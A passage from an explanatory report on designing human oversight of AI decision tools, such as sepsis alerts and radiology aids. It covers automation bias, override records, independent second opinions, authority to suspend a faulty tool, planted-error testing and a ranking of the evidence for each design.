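Going by seniority would be simpler, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the simulation *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists judged written breast-imaging cases. The odds of automation bias were about 90% lower among those with more training, but this estimate rests on 20 trainees. In a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, moderately experienced radiologists rated 81% of mammograms correctly with good advice and 25% with bad advice, hardly better than beginners. Only very experienced radiologists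 did noticeably better.

Individual records take a long time to build. A nurse as good as those in the earlier example of 1,000 sepsis alerts (96% of overrides right, against 88% if they had chosen at random) would need about 80 overrides to have a four-in-five chance of standing out from a colleague who was guessing. Most nurses will not reach that number before the software changes. Records for each type of case grow faster because the whole staff contributes to them. If 30 nurses together have overridden 80 alerts for dialysis patients and were nearly always right, the hospital can let every nurse override those alerts without a signature.

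Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a similar bargain, "deference to audit", between American courts and government agencies. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. An agency would earn deference through evidence about its tools, rather than through its expertise as in the past.

When deference depends on measured skill, people have a reason to protect their records. A nurse might avoid overriding the AI in difficult cases, where her judgement is often most useful. Managers might rate agreeable staff as more skilled. Publishing the criteria in advance and testing everyone with errors planted in the AI's recommendations would make both behaviours harder.

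### Second opinions and the power to stop the tool

A hospital can get a second opinion fastest if it has already named someone to give it. The EDPS describes two forms of second opinion. In a sequential review, one person decides and another confirms or challenges the decision. In a parallel review, two people assess the case at the same time without knowing each other's view.

A second reviewer catches more errors when their judgement is independent of the first's. If two people each miss 20% of the software's errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of the errors (0.2 × 0.2) will get past both. If persuasive recommendations mislead both people in the same cases, 20% will still get through, and the second person will catch nothing the first missed. The second person should therefore examine the patient before seeing either the alert or the first nurse's opinion.

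Two reviewers can also each assume that the other is checking. Gaube and colleagues found this risk in a worked example of a hiring process with two official overseers. An organisation can misuse second opinions by requiring them only for overrides, or by letting a manager choose a colleague who usually agrees. The EDPS wants a written procedure for settling disagreements, with senior management as a last resort. Leaving the final decision to senior managers is risky if they also set the targets, which is why airlines keep production managers out of such decisions.

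Overrides correct one case at a time, while a fault in the software can affect every case. In Allegheny County, staff corrected many of the wrong scores family by family while the faulty queries kept producing new ones. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers "stop-the-line" authority, which lets them halt a whole system without reprisals if they suspect it is faulty. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a clinical lead suspends a scan-reading tool for the affected conditions, tells the hospital's digital team and reports the fault to the vendor.

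Stopping a tool that works can also lead to deaths, given the lower death rate in the large trial of sepsis alerts. A sensible rule might let two front-line staff together suspend the tool for one type of patient, and require a named specialist to confirm or lift the suspension within a few hours. Staff might abuse this to get rid of tiresome alerts, but the specialist would soon notice. The organisation could abuse the rule less visibly, by interrogating staff after every suspension. Nobody would then suspend the tool, and managers could cite the lack of suspensions as proof that it is safe. Green's objection to human reviewers would then apply to the right to suspend as well.

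### How good the evidence is

The table ranks the designs by the strength of the evidence that they improve decisions, which is different from how promising they are.

| Rank | Design | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own judgement before the output | Controlled experiments, with mixed results |
| 2 | Error rates and known blind spots | Experiments on related kinds of information and training, with inconsistent results |
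| 3 | Planted errors | Working use in X-ray screening, and use as a measure in many experiments |
| 4 | Independent second opinions | Long use in aviation and other safety-critical work |
| 5 | Discretion based on a record | Studies showing that skill at overriding varies |
| 6 | Review of outcomes on both sides | Researchers' studies of past decisions |
| 7 | Reasons for both choices, audits of fast agreement, power to suspend | Argument and official recommendations |

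Researchers appear to have tested the top two designs only in laboratory or online experiments and simulated cases, where a wrong answer could not hurt anyone. Organisations have used planted errors and second opinions in real work for years, but alongside so many other safeguards that it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Planted errors rank third as a remedy, but they are the most direct way to measure whether the other designs work.

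A hospital could produce better evidence at modest cost by introducing one design ward by ward, in random order, as the units in the sepsis trial did with their alerts. Before and after each change, it would count the planted errors that staff caught and the correct recommendations they rejected.
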